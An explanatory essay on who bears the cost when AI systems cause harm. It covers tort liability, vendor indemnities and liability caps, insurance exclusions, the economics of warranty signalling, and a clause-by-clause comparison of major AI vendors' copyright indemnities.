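# What vendor indemnities and insurance exclusions reveal about AI risk

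## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Vendor indemnities and insurance exclusions help determine who pays when an AI system causes harm. A vendor indemnity is an AI seller's promise to defend a business customer against specified kinds of claims and pay what the customer owes as a result. An insurance exclusion is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. Large vendors now promise to defend business customers against copyright suits but refuse responsibility for many other failures. Insurers have started to add AI exclusions to ordinary business policies, and some sell affirmative AI cover, which expressly covers stated AI failures.

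Three roles recur in these arrangements. The developer builds a model, the vendor sells access to it, and the deployer is the business customer that uses it. One firm is often both developer and vendor.

An invented case shows how money moves between the parties. A hardware retailer runs a chatbot on its website, built on a language model rented from a vendor. A customer asks how to clear a stained drain. The chatbot recommends pouring bleach on top of the acid cleaner already in the pipe, and the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The customer and their daughter, who was in the next room, each spend a week in hospital. Their damages come to $900,000.

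### The family's claim

The family's obvious target is the retailer. In the United States they would probably sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongly harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a firm owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. The duty does not come from a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it, so the daughter, who never visited the website, can sue too.

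The retailer might argue that a machine gave the advice. Air Canada tried that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page of the same site correctly said that customers could not claim it after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. The ruling binds no court that hears an injury case, but its reasoning carries over easily because a customer has no way of knowing which parts of a company's website to trust.

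The family can also sue the vendor, though the outcome is less certain. Ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current US law, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The family would have to show that the vendor took too little care in building or releasing the model. Product liability, the law on defective goods, might in some circumstances spare them that proof, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

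In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had allegedly become addicted to a chatbot character. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because she alleged that Google had built the app's underlying model and helped to integrate it. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that, by this reasoning, any firm that lets others build on its model could owe damages for whatever harm their products do. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested the theory.

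Physical injury puts the family in a fairly strong position. Had the chatbot cost them only money or peace of mind, US negligence law might have given them nothing, because the duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm is narrow. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer after its developer was careless: under existing negligence doctrine the developer owes that consumer no duty. (Moffatt did recover lost money, in Canada, because the tribunal found a duty in the relationship between a company and its customer.)

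### The contract between retailer and vendor

Suppose the retailer pays the family and then tries to recover the money from the vendor. Three kinds of term in their contract matter here. The first is the indemnity, sometimes called a hold-harmless agreement, in which the vendor promises to cover certain claims. The second is the carve-out, which usually accompanies an indemnity and excludes claims it would otherwise cover, such as those where the customer altered the product. The third is the liability cap, which limits how much one party can owe the other, often based on the fees paid over a stated period.

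In the invented case, the vendor's indemnity covers only copyright claims, so the retailer has to argue that the vendor broke the contract by supplying a faulty service. The contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, which came to $60,000 last year. The retailer can recover no more than that from its $900,000 loss, even if the vendor was badly at fault.

None of this affects the daughter's claim, because she signed nothing. If she sues the vendor and wins, the vendor owes her full damages whatever it agreed with the retailer, since a contract allocates losses only among its parties and tort law also protects people outside it. The customer's position is less clear, because the customer may have accepted the retailer's own terms of use, which a court may or may not enforce. Air Canada relied on such terms but never produced them, and its argument failed.

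European law makes the same distinction explicitly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) governs defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A firm that puts its own name on a product can count as the manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside it. The injured person may collect the whole sum from either firm, and no contract can limit what either firm owes that person. Whichever firm pays can then claim against the other, but a manufacturer that builds in software from a small company can agree in advance to give up its claim against that company. The manufacturer then bears the loss alone, and the injured person can still claim against both firms.

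### The insurer and the reinsurer

The retailer pays a yearly premium for its insurance. Its policy has a $50,000 deductible, which is the part of a loss that the retailer bears itself. The insurer will pay at most $1 million for any one claim (the per-claim limit) and $2 million for all claims in the policy period (the aggregate limit). Some insurers add a sub-limit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss, such as losses involving AI.

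If the policy covers the accident, the retailer pays $50,000 and the insurer $850,000. If two more households follow the same advice in the same year, with the same result, the insurer pays $850,000 for the second claim but only $300,000 for the third, because that payment reaches the policy's aggregate limit. The retailer owes the rest. It could owe even more, because many policies treat claims with a common cause as a single claim, in which case one limit of $1 million would cover all three households.

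Insurers buy their own insurance from companies called reinsurers. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, describes one common arrangement, excess of loss reinsurance, in which the insurer pays up to a fixed sum and the reinsurer pays the rest. If the retailer's insurer pays the first $500,000 of each claim, the reinsurer contributes $350,000 to the family's compensation. Reinsurers therefore take on the large losses of many insurers, and their willingness to cover a risk affects what those insurers can sell.

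An insurer that has paid a claim normally takes over its customer's right to sue whoever else was at fault, which is called subrogation. The cap on the vendor's liability still applies, so the insurer and the retailer together can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor that supplied the model. Unless the family sues the vendor directly, the vendor bears less than 7 percent of the loss.

The vendor may have insurance that covers that sum, but many cyber policies exclude liability that a firm has taken on by contract, according to *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026), a note by the law firm Buchalter on AI and existing insurance. A vendor that relies on such a policy pays for its indemnities itself.

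### Which policy pays

The discussion so far assumed that the retailer had the right policy. Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of claim. The family's injuries belong under commercial general liability (CGL), the standard US business policy for other people's claims of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). Insurers change standard wording by attaching a form called an endorsement, which overrides the main text. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced an endorsement that excludes all three kinds of harm when they arise from generative AI, according to Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders.

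If the retailer's insurer has attached that form, few other policies would cover the family's claim. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that a firm's professional or technical service was faulty. It suits the vendor better than the retailer, since technology E&O may cover complaints from business customers that the model gives inaccurate results. But Buchalter points out that these policies typically exclude bodily injury and property damage, and the family's whole claim is for bodily injury.

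Cyber insurance covers break-ins, data breaches and ransomware. It might pay if an attacker exploited a security flaw in a chatbot to extract customers' addresses. An answer that the chatbot invents on its own is not a security incident, and *Old Policies for New Technology*, a survey by the law firm Ropes & Gray, concludes that such errors will not usually trigger a cyber policy.

The last policy, directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, protects a company's managers against claims about how they ran it. Shareholders who believe that executives exaggerated the abilities of the company's AI might bring such a claim, but a poisoned customer would not. The retailer could therefore hold all four policies and still owe the family the full $900,000.

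Which insurance policy applies depends largely on how the claimant frames the complaint. Fenwick calls this classification risk, because one AI system can give rise to several legal claims and each may fall under a different policy. For example, if a hiring tool rejects older applicants, the resulting discrimination claim falls under employment practices liability insurance. The company being sued does not control the framing, because the claimant writes the complaint.

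### When the wording is unclear

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI. Insurers use the term "silent AI" for losses that a policy neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes. Ropes & Gray observes that this uncertainty hurts both insurers and businesses. An insurer may be carrying risks it never charged for, and a business may discover after an accident that its insurer disputes coverage, or may never make a claim that the insurer would have had to pay.

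Courts tend to read ambiguous insurance policy wording in the policyholder's favour, a principle called *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward"). Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders, says the rule exists because the insurer writes the form in advance and the customer cannot negotiate the language. The firm adds that the rule applies more strongly to terms the insurer left undefined, as it could easily do with "artificial intelligence".

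The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance*, an influential summary of US law, gives another justification for the rule. According to the passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *RLLI Section 4*, some ambiguity is unavoidable, and the rule spreads the cost of that ambiguity over all policyholders instead of leaving it with one unlucky firm. The casebook also raises the question of whether large, well-advised companies should benefit from a rule meant for buyers with no bargaining power.

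Insurers still win many coverage disputes, because the rule helps policyholders only when a court finds the wording ambiguous. But since ambiguity tends to cost insurers money, they have a reason to write clear AI exclusions largely regardless of how dangerous they think chatbots are.

### Four obstacles to insuring a risk

Insurers also have to account for losses that cluster and for moral hazard, which arises when a party has less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. They respond to moral hazard with deductibles, premiums that reflect each buyer's risk, monitoring, and conditions on cover (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

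Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy insurance that is sold to everyone at one price. If an insurer charged every retailer the same for chatbot cover, those with the worst chatbots would be the most eager to buy it, and their claims would raise the price for everyone else.

A correlated loss consists of many claims that arise together from one cause. If the vendor's model gave the same wrong advice on the websites of three thousand retailers, an insurer that covered a large share of them could not count on premiums from retailers without claims to pay for the others' losses.

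A firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages it might owe. Liability deters such a firm too little because, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, the threat of damages gives it no financial reason to guard against harm beyond what it can afford to pay.

Every firm in the chain has to decide which of these losses to accept, and at what price. Some of them know a good deal about how AI systems fail, and they risk their own money on the decision. What can an outsider learn about AI risk from which losses each firm agrees to cover?

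## When a contract term shows what a firm believes about a risk

In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studied a simpler version of this question when they tried to explain why manufacturers offer warranties. A warranty is a seller's promise to repair, replace or pay if a product fails, so it closely resembles an AI vendor's indemnity. Some economists took a seller's refusal to offer one as a sign of a bad product, while others thought it showed only that the buyer could prevent or insure the loss more cheaply than the seller.

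### Warranties as signals of quality

If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they pay the same price for both, and a firm that spends more to make a good product cannot earn the money back. A warranty can help because the same promise costs more to a firm whose products fail more often.

Suppose two firms make water pumps that look alike, but one firm's pumps fail 2 percent of the time and the other's fail 20 percent of the time. A pump is worth $1,000 to its buyer if it works and nothing if it fails. A promise to pay $1,000 for every failure costs the reliable firm $20 per pump on average and the unreliable firm $200. If buyers will pay $100 extra for a pump with this warranty, the reliable firm gains $80 per pump by offering it, while the unreliable firm would lose $100. Only the reliable firm offers the warranty, so buyers can infer that a pump sold with it is good.

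The inference works as long as the unreliable firm has no reason to imitate the reliable one, which requires that:

reliable firm's expected claims < extra price buyers pay < unreliable firm's expected claims

In this case the extra price has to fall between $20 and $200. If reliable pumps cost more to build, the extra price has to cover that difference too. But *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* points out that when a firm bears substantial liability for harm to its customers, the safer product can cost less to supply, counting both manufacturing and liability.

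In Michael Spence's 1977 formal model of warranties as signals, many firms compete, their production costs depend on quality, and the better firms offer larger warranties. Grossman (1981) writes in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that buyers must already know how warranties and quality are related in that market. Golding, in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, questions another assumption of such models, that every buyer with a faulty product makes a claim. If only a quarter of pump buyers made claims, the promise would cost the unreliable firm $50 per pump, less than the extra $100, so imitation would be profitable.

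Grossman wanted a result that would hold for a single seller of a new product that buyers have no experience with. The argument starts with a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number in a box but may not lie. A seller with seven apples in a box would label it "at least seven", because buyers would pay more for that than for "at least six". Buyers can therefore assume that a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six, and that an unmarked box is empty.

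The same reasoning applies to warranties. Suppose one firm makes all the pumps, and buyers value a working pump at $1,000 but do not know how often the pumps fail. The firm can always charge $1,000 with a full warranty, because the buyer then gets either a working pump or the money back. Charging $900 with no warranty earns the firm more only if over 10 percent of its pumps fail. A buyer who works this out will value the pump at less than $900 and refuse to buy. Any partial warranty fails for the same reason. In the model, even a bad seller ends up offering a full warranty, because buyers treat anything less as evidence of poor quality.

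The proof assumes that buyers cannot affect how often the product fails. Grossman relaxes this slightly, to cases where the best level of cover would be the same whatever the product's quality. AI customers have far more influence than that, because they choose what the model does, write its instructions and decide whether a person checks the output. So the proof does not show that a vendor admits its model gives bad advice when it covers copyright claims but not bad advice.

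Grossman was also surprised that sellers do not offer more warranties. People can insure against theft, for instance, but usually not with the company that sold them the burglar alarm. Buyers lose a lot of information as a result, because they can't learn which alarms work from an insurer that charges every alarm owner the same price. Similarly, they can't learn much about an AI model from an insurance policy for AI users unless the insurer varies its terms by model.

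### Exclusions that follow the cheaper precaution

In *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, Priest (1981) noted that a product lasts longer if the manufacturer builds it well and if the buyer chooses the right model, uses it properly and looks after it. Priest proposed that warranty terms depend solely on which party can do each of these things, or insure against the remaining losses, at lower cost. This became known as the investment theory because both parties invest in keeping the product useful.

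Refrigerator warranties, for example, exclude dislodged shelves. The owner can push a shelf back into place, whereas the manufacturer would have to send someone to the house. The exclusion therefore doesn't suggest that the shelves are unusually bad.

For losses too expensive for either the manufacturer or the customer to prevent, Priest asked which of them was the better insurer. A manufacturer is a poor insurer when losses vary greatly between customers, because it cannot cheaply sort customers by risk. A freezer failure might cost a household a few dollars of peas and a restaurant its week's stock of meat. Such losses, which follow from a failure instead of being part of it, are called consequential damages. If the warranty covered them, the purchase price would include the cost of that coverage, and the household would help pay for the restaurant's protection. Priest therefore expected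 manufacturers to exclude consequential damages and leave the restaurant to buy its own insurance.

The two theories lead to different conclusions in the case of the retailer whose chatbot recommended mixing bleach with drain cleaner. If its vendor refuses to pay for harmful advice, the signalling theory suggests that the vendor has doubts about the model. Priest's theory suggests that the retailer is better placed to prevent the harm, because it knows that it sells dangerous chemicals and can test the chatbot on them or block such questions, while the vendor may not even know that the chatbot discusses drains.

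AI companies have given reasons of both kinds. The law firm WSGR reviewed them in *Will Indemnification Commitments Address Market Demands in AI?* (2024), written when vendors were starting to promise cover for copyright claims. It lists three reasons vendors hesitated: lawsuits over training data, users who deliberately ask for infringing material, and uses the vendor never foresaw. The last two fit Priest's theory well. Microsoft said it made the promise anyway because it wanted to stand behind its customers, was the better party to bear the loss, and had already built safeguards into the product. The first of these reasons is closer to advertising, the second fits Priest's theory, and the third is the kind of claim about quality that a warranty is supposed to back.

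### When both sides can slacken

Priest's division of responsibility is harder to write into a contract when neither party can see what the other does, as is often the case. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, modelled a product whose performance depends on hidden effort by both the seller and the buyer. A full warranty gives the buyer little reason to take care, while having no warranty gives the seller less reason to build the product well. The best contract therefore covers only part of the loss, so that both parties bear some of it.

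A liability cap can work this way. A vendor that owes up to a year's fees when its service fails has some reason to prevent failures, and a customer who bears any loss above that has a reason to check the output. But a year's fees may be too little to affect the vendor, and the model does not support any particular cap.

Partial cover also makes quality harder to infer. In *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard*, Lutz (1989) took a model very similar to Grossman's and added a buyer whose care of the product nobody else can observe, so the warranty cannot depend on it. Under two different assumptions about how quality and maintenance combine, Lutz found that a firm can signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price. An outsider who ranked firms by how generous their warranties were would then get the order wrong.

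Low warranties can mislead buyers too. In *Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions*, Michel (2018) describes a market where a firm sells a poor product with a low warranty, which naive customers wrongly take as a sign of quality, so they overpay. In both models the price matters as well as the promise, but the price of most AI indemnities is hard to find because vendors include them in the subscription.

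### Tests on real warranties

Priest tested the theories on 62 warranties that manufacturers issued in 1974. Under one rival theory, powerful firms impose harsh terms on their customers, so cover should have been worse where a manufacturer had a larger market share or fewer competitors. Priest found no such pattern. The signalling theory did somewhat better. As it predicts, the most visible terms tended to be similar within an industry, but products with longer working lives did not come with longer warranties. Priest concluded that the investment theory explained the variation best.

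Whitford (1982) argued in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* that that conclusion went further than the evidence. Priest had shown that many of the terms could have a cost-based reason, but he had not measured whose costs were actually lower. For instance, two-thirds of the warranties made the buyer pay to send a faulty product back. Priest suggested that buyers who lived near a service centre would rather pay their own postage than subsidise everyone else's. Whitford replied that the charge might equally be meant to discourage claims.

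Some of the data fitted the investment theory badly. The sample included only two clothes-dryer warranties, but both excluded consequential damages, while none of the kitchen-range warranties did. Priest could explain this only if injuries from dryers varied more between households than injuries from ranges, which Whitford thought implausible. The more general objection was that costs could influence a warranty without being the only influence. That seems right, and it applies equally to reading an AI contract purely as a statement about quality.

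Wiener (1985), in *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability?*, found more support for signalling. In several classes of consumer goods, warranties were related to the reliability ratings in *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products. Earlier studies by Bryant and Gerner had not supported the theory. Wiener's results may differ from Priest's partly because they used different measures, since a long working life is not the same as a good rating. Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, offer a reason why a seller who is confident in a product might still give it a warranty much shorter than its life, which is that the seller cannot see how carefully the buyer uses it.

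Security software is a closer parallel to AI than household appliances are. Since 2014, some vendors have promised to pay customers when their product fails to stop an attack. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, gathered 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and other devices. The five with such a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, compared with 4.46 for the rest. The signalling theory predicts this gap, but the ratings also reflect things like customer service. With only five warranted products, a couple of well-run companies could also account for much of the difference.

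The wording of these warranties is more revealing than the ratings. Woods found that vendors accept liability only for failures their product was designed to prevent. One backup company will reimburse a ransom paid to unlock encrypted files, because a working backup should make that payment unnecessary. It will not reimburse a ransom paid to stop criminals from publishing stolen data, because a backup can't keep data secret. In this case, the warranty covers only losses the vendor can control.

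Other warranties are harder to interpret this way. *Cyber warranties* (Woods and Moore, 2020) examined 15 and found that ten offered only to repair or replace the product. None covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties. One monitoring company paid only for breaches by sophisticated, persistent attackers, although simpler attacks are presumably easier to detect. If firms always excluded the failures they feared most, that company would have excluded sophisticated attacks instead. Some vendors had also passed the risk to an insurer, so they would not pay claims entirely with their own money.

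### The vendor's decision

An AI vendor deciding whether to make a promise faces much the same arithmetic as the pump maker, with a couple of extra costs. It gains from making the promise to a customer when:

added revenue > (probability of a claim × loss per claim) + defence costs + cost of capital

Added revenue is what the customer pays because of the promise, including the whole profit on the sale if the customer would not otherwise have bought. It can be substantial. *Service Competition and Product Quality in the U.S. Automobile Industry* estimates that the median car buyer would pay about $850 for one year of warranty. Defence costs are the lawyers' bills, which the vendor pays even when it wins. The cost of capital is what the vendor gives up by keeping money available for a bad year instead of investing it.

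Suppose a successful copyright claim against a customer would cost $3 million, and each customer has a 0.1 percent chance of one in any year. The expected cost is then $3,000 per customer a year. If the vendor installs a filter that blocks output too close to existing works, and this cuts the probability to 0.02 percent, the expected cost falls to $600. If the indemnity brings in $1,500 a year from each customer, the vendor would lose an average of $1,500 per customer without the filter, before legal fees, but would have $900 left for defence costs and capital with it. The filter runs on the vendor's own servers and protects every customer, so the vendor does not need to know much about any of them.

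Now suppose that the $3 million loss comes from bad advice. For a customer who uses the model to draft internal memos, the annual probability might be 0.01 percent and the expected cost $300. For a customer who lets it answer medical questions with nobody checking, the probability might be 2 percent and the expected cost $60,000. If nine in ten customers are memo writers and the rest are medical users, the average expected cost is $6,270. The vendor cannot sell the promise at that price, because the memo writers would be paying $6,270 for protection worth $300. Once they decline, only the medical users are left, at an expected cost of $60,000 each. Insurers call this adverse selection. The vendor could price each use separately, but it would have to find out how every customer uses the model and check that the use doesn't change.

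In this example, the vendor does not change its model or its opinion of the model. It refuses to cover bad advice even though it thinks bad advice is a smaller risk than a copyright claim for nine-tenths of its customers.

An outsider can also use the price of a promise to estimate what the vendor believes about the risk. A vendor that charges $1,500 for an unlimited promise, and does not expect to lose money on it, must believe that a $3 million claim has a probability below 0.05 percent a year. Legal and capital costs lower that ceiling. If the vendor caps the promise at $60,000, however, the same $1,500 would cover the expected loss from a claim with a probability of up to 2.5 percent, so a capped promise is much weaker evidence of safety. A refusal to cover the risk does not set an upper or lower limit on the probability, because a vendor might refuse if it expects constant disasters,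 or if it expects almost none but cannot tell which customers will have them.

The calculation assumes that the vendor wants to profit from the promise itself. A vendor might instead accept losses on it for a few years to win customers, and then the ceiling would be too low.

### Other explanations for the same term

An AI disclaimer shows what a vendor believes about AI only where it differs from the vendor's contracts for ordinary software. Marotta-Wurgler (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software License Agreements*, studied 647 licences and found that almost all favoured the software company more than the law's default rules do. Lawyers also add terms out of habit. Whitford noticed that some of the manufacturers in Priest's study excluded liability for personal injury even though the exclusion had almost no legal effect, and suspected that its use depended on how closely lawyers were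 involved in the drafting.

Habits like these can last because a firm that never pays for a failure doesn't learn what paying would cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler point out that a warranty exposes a firm to claims but teaches it their true cost, and that a disclaimer saves money in the short run but prevents this learning. A vendor might therefore refuse to cover bad advice because it has no idea how likely bad advice is, and insurers also dislike unknown probabilities.

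A vendor's promise to protect its customers may be marketing rather than evidence of what it believes about the risk. The vendor can announce the protection and then take most of it back in the conditions, and few small customers would notice. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. Marketing is a weaker explanation for large business deals, because a bank's lawyers will read the contract. A researcher can test it by comparing the announcement with the conditions and, if possible, with the claims the vendor has paid. A vendor that believes it has the risk under control can offer broad wording, since it expects few claims.

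Studies have found little evidence that bargaining power explains contract terms, although many customers would say it does. Priest found no sign of it in warranties, and Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, found little in the same 647 software licences. But both studies looked at standard terms, and large AI customers often negotiate their own. If a vendor gives a big customer better protection than a small one for the same model and the same use, the difference probably comes from bargaining power, because the technical risk is the same.

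Legal uncertainty might also make a vendor refuse to cover a claim, because a claim is hard to price before courts have decided how to treat it. But this can't be the full explanation, because vendors began to cover copyright claims while the main lawsuits were still pending, as WSGR noted at the time. A researcher could try to isolate the effect of the law by looking for a term that changed soon after a ruling or a new statute while the model stayed the same, or for a vendor that offered different terms for the same model in two countries.

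A vendor worried about its customers' conduct should be willing to pay for losses once it controls that conduct. One of the security companies that Woods and Moore studied did roughly this by honouring its warranty only if customers gave up the ability to change the product's settings. The AI equivalent would be a vendor that refuses to cover a general-purpose model but covers a narrow tool it configures and runs itself, such as one for summarising invoices. If it refuses to cover the invoice tool as well, customer conduct is a weak explanation, and the vendor's doubts about the model become a more likely one.

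The last alternative is correlated loss. A vendor might have 10,000 customers, each with a 0.02 percent annual chance of a $3 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect about two a year, costing $6 million, and a year with ten would be very rare. If instead a single fault with the same 0.02 percent annual chance would hit every customer at once, the average annual cost is still $6 million, but the vendor owes $30 billion in the year it happens. Few companies could keep that much in reserve, so the cost of capital alone might rule out the promise. A vendor with this worry could still agree to pay individual claims up to a fixed total for all customers, whereas one that thinks its model is unreliable would not want to pay even small, isolated claims.

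## Copyright: the risk AI vendors agree to carry

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all promise to defend paying business customers against copyright infringement suits over a model's output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon put no limit on what they will pay. All five attach conditions, which differ more than a customer would expect from the announcements.

The promise extends an older one, in which software companies routinely defend customers against claims that the software itself infringes someone's rights. The version in the Microsoft Customer Agreement, reproduced by the contract database Law Insider, covers products that the customer pays for and has neither altered nor combined with anything else. That was enough when customers wrote their own documents. With generative AI, a customer can be sued for publishing a paragraph that the software wrote, even if nobody claims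 that the software itself infringes.

Vendors began to fill this gap in 2023. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already offered narrow protection for its coding assistant. Microsoft announced a broader commitment for its Copilot products on 7 September, followed by IBM for its watsonx platform on 28 September and Google in October, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. OpenAI and Anthropic joined soon afterwards. Michael Cherry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), asked whether a customer could enforce a promise made only in a blog post. The vendors have since put their promises into their contracts, so Cherry's question now matters less than what the contracts require of the customer. Google Cloud had hinted at such requirements in its announcement, which offered protection "assuming your company is following responsible AI practices".

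### From the first letter to the payment

Suppose the hardware retailer from the earlier example uses its rented model to write a leaflet about clearing drains and prints 40,000 copies. A publisher then complains that two pages come almost word for word from its home-repair manual, and demands money.

The retailer should stop handing out the leaflet at once. Google Cloud does not cover a customer that keeps using the output after the rightsholder complains, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, excludes claims that arise after the customer receives notice to stop. The retailer also has to tell the vendor promptly. AWS makes prompt written notice a condition of its indemnity, but under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, late notice releases Anthropic from its obligation only if the delay materially harms the defence.

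The vendor then checks whether its indemnity applies by asking what the retailer typed, which filters were on and whether anyone edited the text. AWS requires customers to keep enough records to answer such questions. A retailer that deleted its prompts could lose its protection for that reason alone.

If the vendor accepts the claim, it chooses the lawyers, decides what to argue and negotiates any settlement. An Anthropic customer can reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or take on a continuing obligation. OpenAI can settle without the customer's consent as long as the settlement doesn't make the customer liable, take away any of its rights or require it to admit anything. AWS needs the customer's consent to any settlement, but the customer can't withhold it unreasonably.

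If the defence costs $600,000 and the court awards the publisher $20,000, the vendor pays both. The retailer still loses the money it spent on the leaflets, because the indemnity covers only the publisher's claim. It also can't recover that money under another part of the contract, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all make the indemnity the customer's only contractual remedy for claims of this kind.

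Anthropic and OpenAI also disclaim any warranty that their services do not infringe other people's rights. The vendor has promised only to deal with a lawsuit, so if the retailer notices the copying and pulps the leaflets before the publisher finds out, the vendor owes the retailer nothing.

### Claims over training and claims over output

A rightsholder can complain that a developer copied protected works to train a model, or that the model's output is too close to a protected work. The second complaint could also be made against the retailer, which had no part in the training but published the leaflet.

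Google Cloud makes separate promises about training data and output. It will defend customers against allegations that Google infringed someone's rights by using data to train its own models, and the clause lists no exceptions for customer conduct. Its promise about output is much narrower. It covers only unmodified output from services that are on a published list and that the customer pays for, and it has five exceptions.

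Anthropic covers both complaints in one clause, which extends to paid use of its services, the data it used to train them, and their output. OpenAI promises in its main agreement to defend customers against claims that its services infringe, and its *Service terms* (2026) add claims over output. Neither clause mentions training data, although a claim that the model itself infringes seems to be a claim about the service. AWS's generative AI clause covers only output, as does Microsoft's commitment, which adds to the company's general promise about its products.

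Without these additions, a customer who owns the output might also have to defend the vendor against claims over it. Microsoft classes output as the customer's data, and its commitment expressly suspends the customer's duty to defend Microsoft against intellectual property claims over that output. OpenAI also gives the customer ownership of output, while its main agreement makes the customer responsible for claims about "Customer Content".

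Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was over pirated books, and involved no customer or model output. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company in a federal court in California. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the Claude models on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without payment, but he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. Courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which would have come to about $72 billion for the roughly 480,000 works in the case. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay about $3,000 per work and destroy the pirated files.

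In the settlement, Anthropic was paying for its own conduct, and it would have owed the same sum without the indemnity it gives customers. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and they did not sue any company for using Claude. The indemnity would have mattered if they had sued a business for using a model built from pirated books. The settlement did not release Anthropic from claims over Claude's output, so an author who finds a copied passage in a customer's brochure can still sue.

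### What the contracts leave out

All five vendors refuse to cover a customer that knew, or should have known, that it was infringing someone's rights. They also exclude claims that arise from the customer's own material. If the retailer uploads a competitor's catalogue and asks for a light rewrite, the vendor will not defend the result. Anthropic's exclusion is broader than the others because it applies to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, whether or not the customer had the right to use them.

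The third common carve-out is for trademarks. Whether a business infringes a trademark depends largely on how it uses the name or logo in trade. A picture of a famous logo may be harmless in an internal slide but unlawful on product packaging, and the vendor doesn't see how the customer uses it. Anthropic also has a carve-out for patents, so if Claude describes a patented manufacturing process and the customer uses it, the customer is responsible for any infringement.

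The vendors differ most over edited output, which matters because few businesses publish a model's text unedited. Google Cloud covers only unmodified output. OpenAI excludes output that was modified, transformed or combined with non-OpenAI products, and the wording does not require the edit to have caused the problem. Read literally, it could exclude the leaflet even if the retailer had only shortened the title. Anthropic excludes modifications and combinations only to the extent that the claim arises from them, so a new title should make no difference to a claim about two copied pages. Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* shows that these carve-outs date from Anthropic's original pledge. Microsoft excludes only changes that the customer should know are likely to infringe, and AWS has no carve-out for edited output.

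The vendors split differently over customised models. If a customer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data, Google Cloud and Microsoft still cover the output as long as the customer had the rights to that data. AWS does not cover infringement that would not have happened without the customisation, even if the customer had the rights to the data.

| Vendor | Claims it covers | Safety filters | Edited output | Customised models | Cap on the indemnity |
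|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Output, in addition to the product itself | Customer must leave them on, and add others to configurable products | Yes, unless the customer should know the change is likely to infringe | Yes, with rights to the data | None in the commitment itself |
| Google Cloud | Training data and output | Customer must not ignore, disable or bypass them | No | Yes, with rights to the data | None in the indemnity clause itself |
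| OpenAI | The service and output | Customer must use them | No | Yes, with rights to the data | Expressly uncapped |
| Anthropic | The service, training data and output | No separate condition | Yes, except where the edit gave rise to the claim | Yes, except where the customer's data or changes gave rise to the claim | Expressly uncapped |
| AWS | Output | Customer must switch them on | Yes | No, if the customisation caused the infringement | Expressly uncapped |

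Microsoft's and Google's promises work through the customer's main agreement with each company, so any limit in that agreement could still matter. The exemption from a liability cap also covers only this kind of claim. Anthropic, for example, limits most of its other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

A customer also has to check that the indemnity covers the product it bought. OpenAI covers output for customers of its API, the interface that lets other software call its models, and for "Enterprise" customers, a term that includes ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. ChatGPT Business appears in the same section of the terms but not in that definition, so a small firm on the Business plan may not have the output indemnity. OpenAI also excludes anything it offers as a beta. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes Google's terms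 for its Workspace office software, which exclude products that Google has not yet generally released.

The list that Google Cloud (2026) published in April included the Gemini language models, the Imagen image models and the Veo video models. Google Cloud excludes anything on its platform that comes under separate terms, such as models from other companies. AWS also excludes models that other developers sell through its Bedrock service. A business that uses the Claude Platform on AWS has to rely on Anthropic's indemnity, even though it is billed through Amazon.

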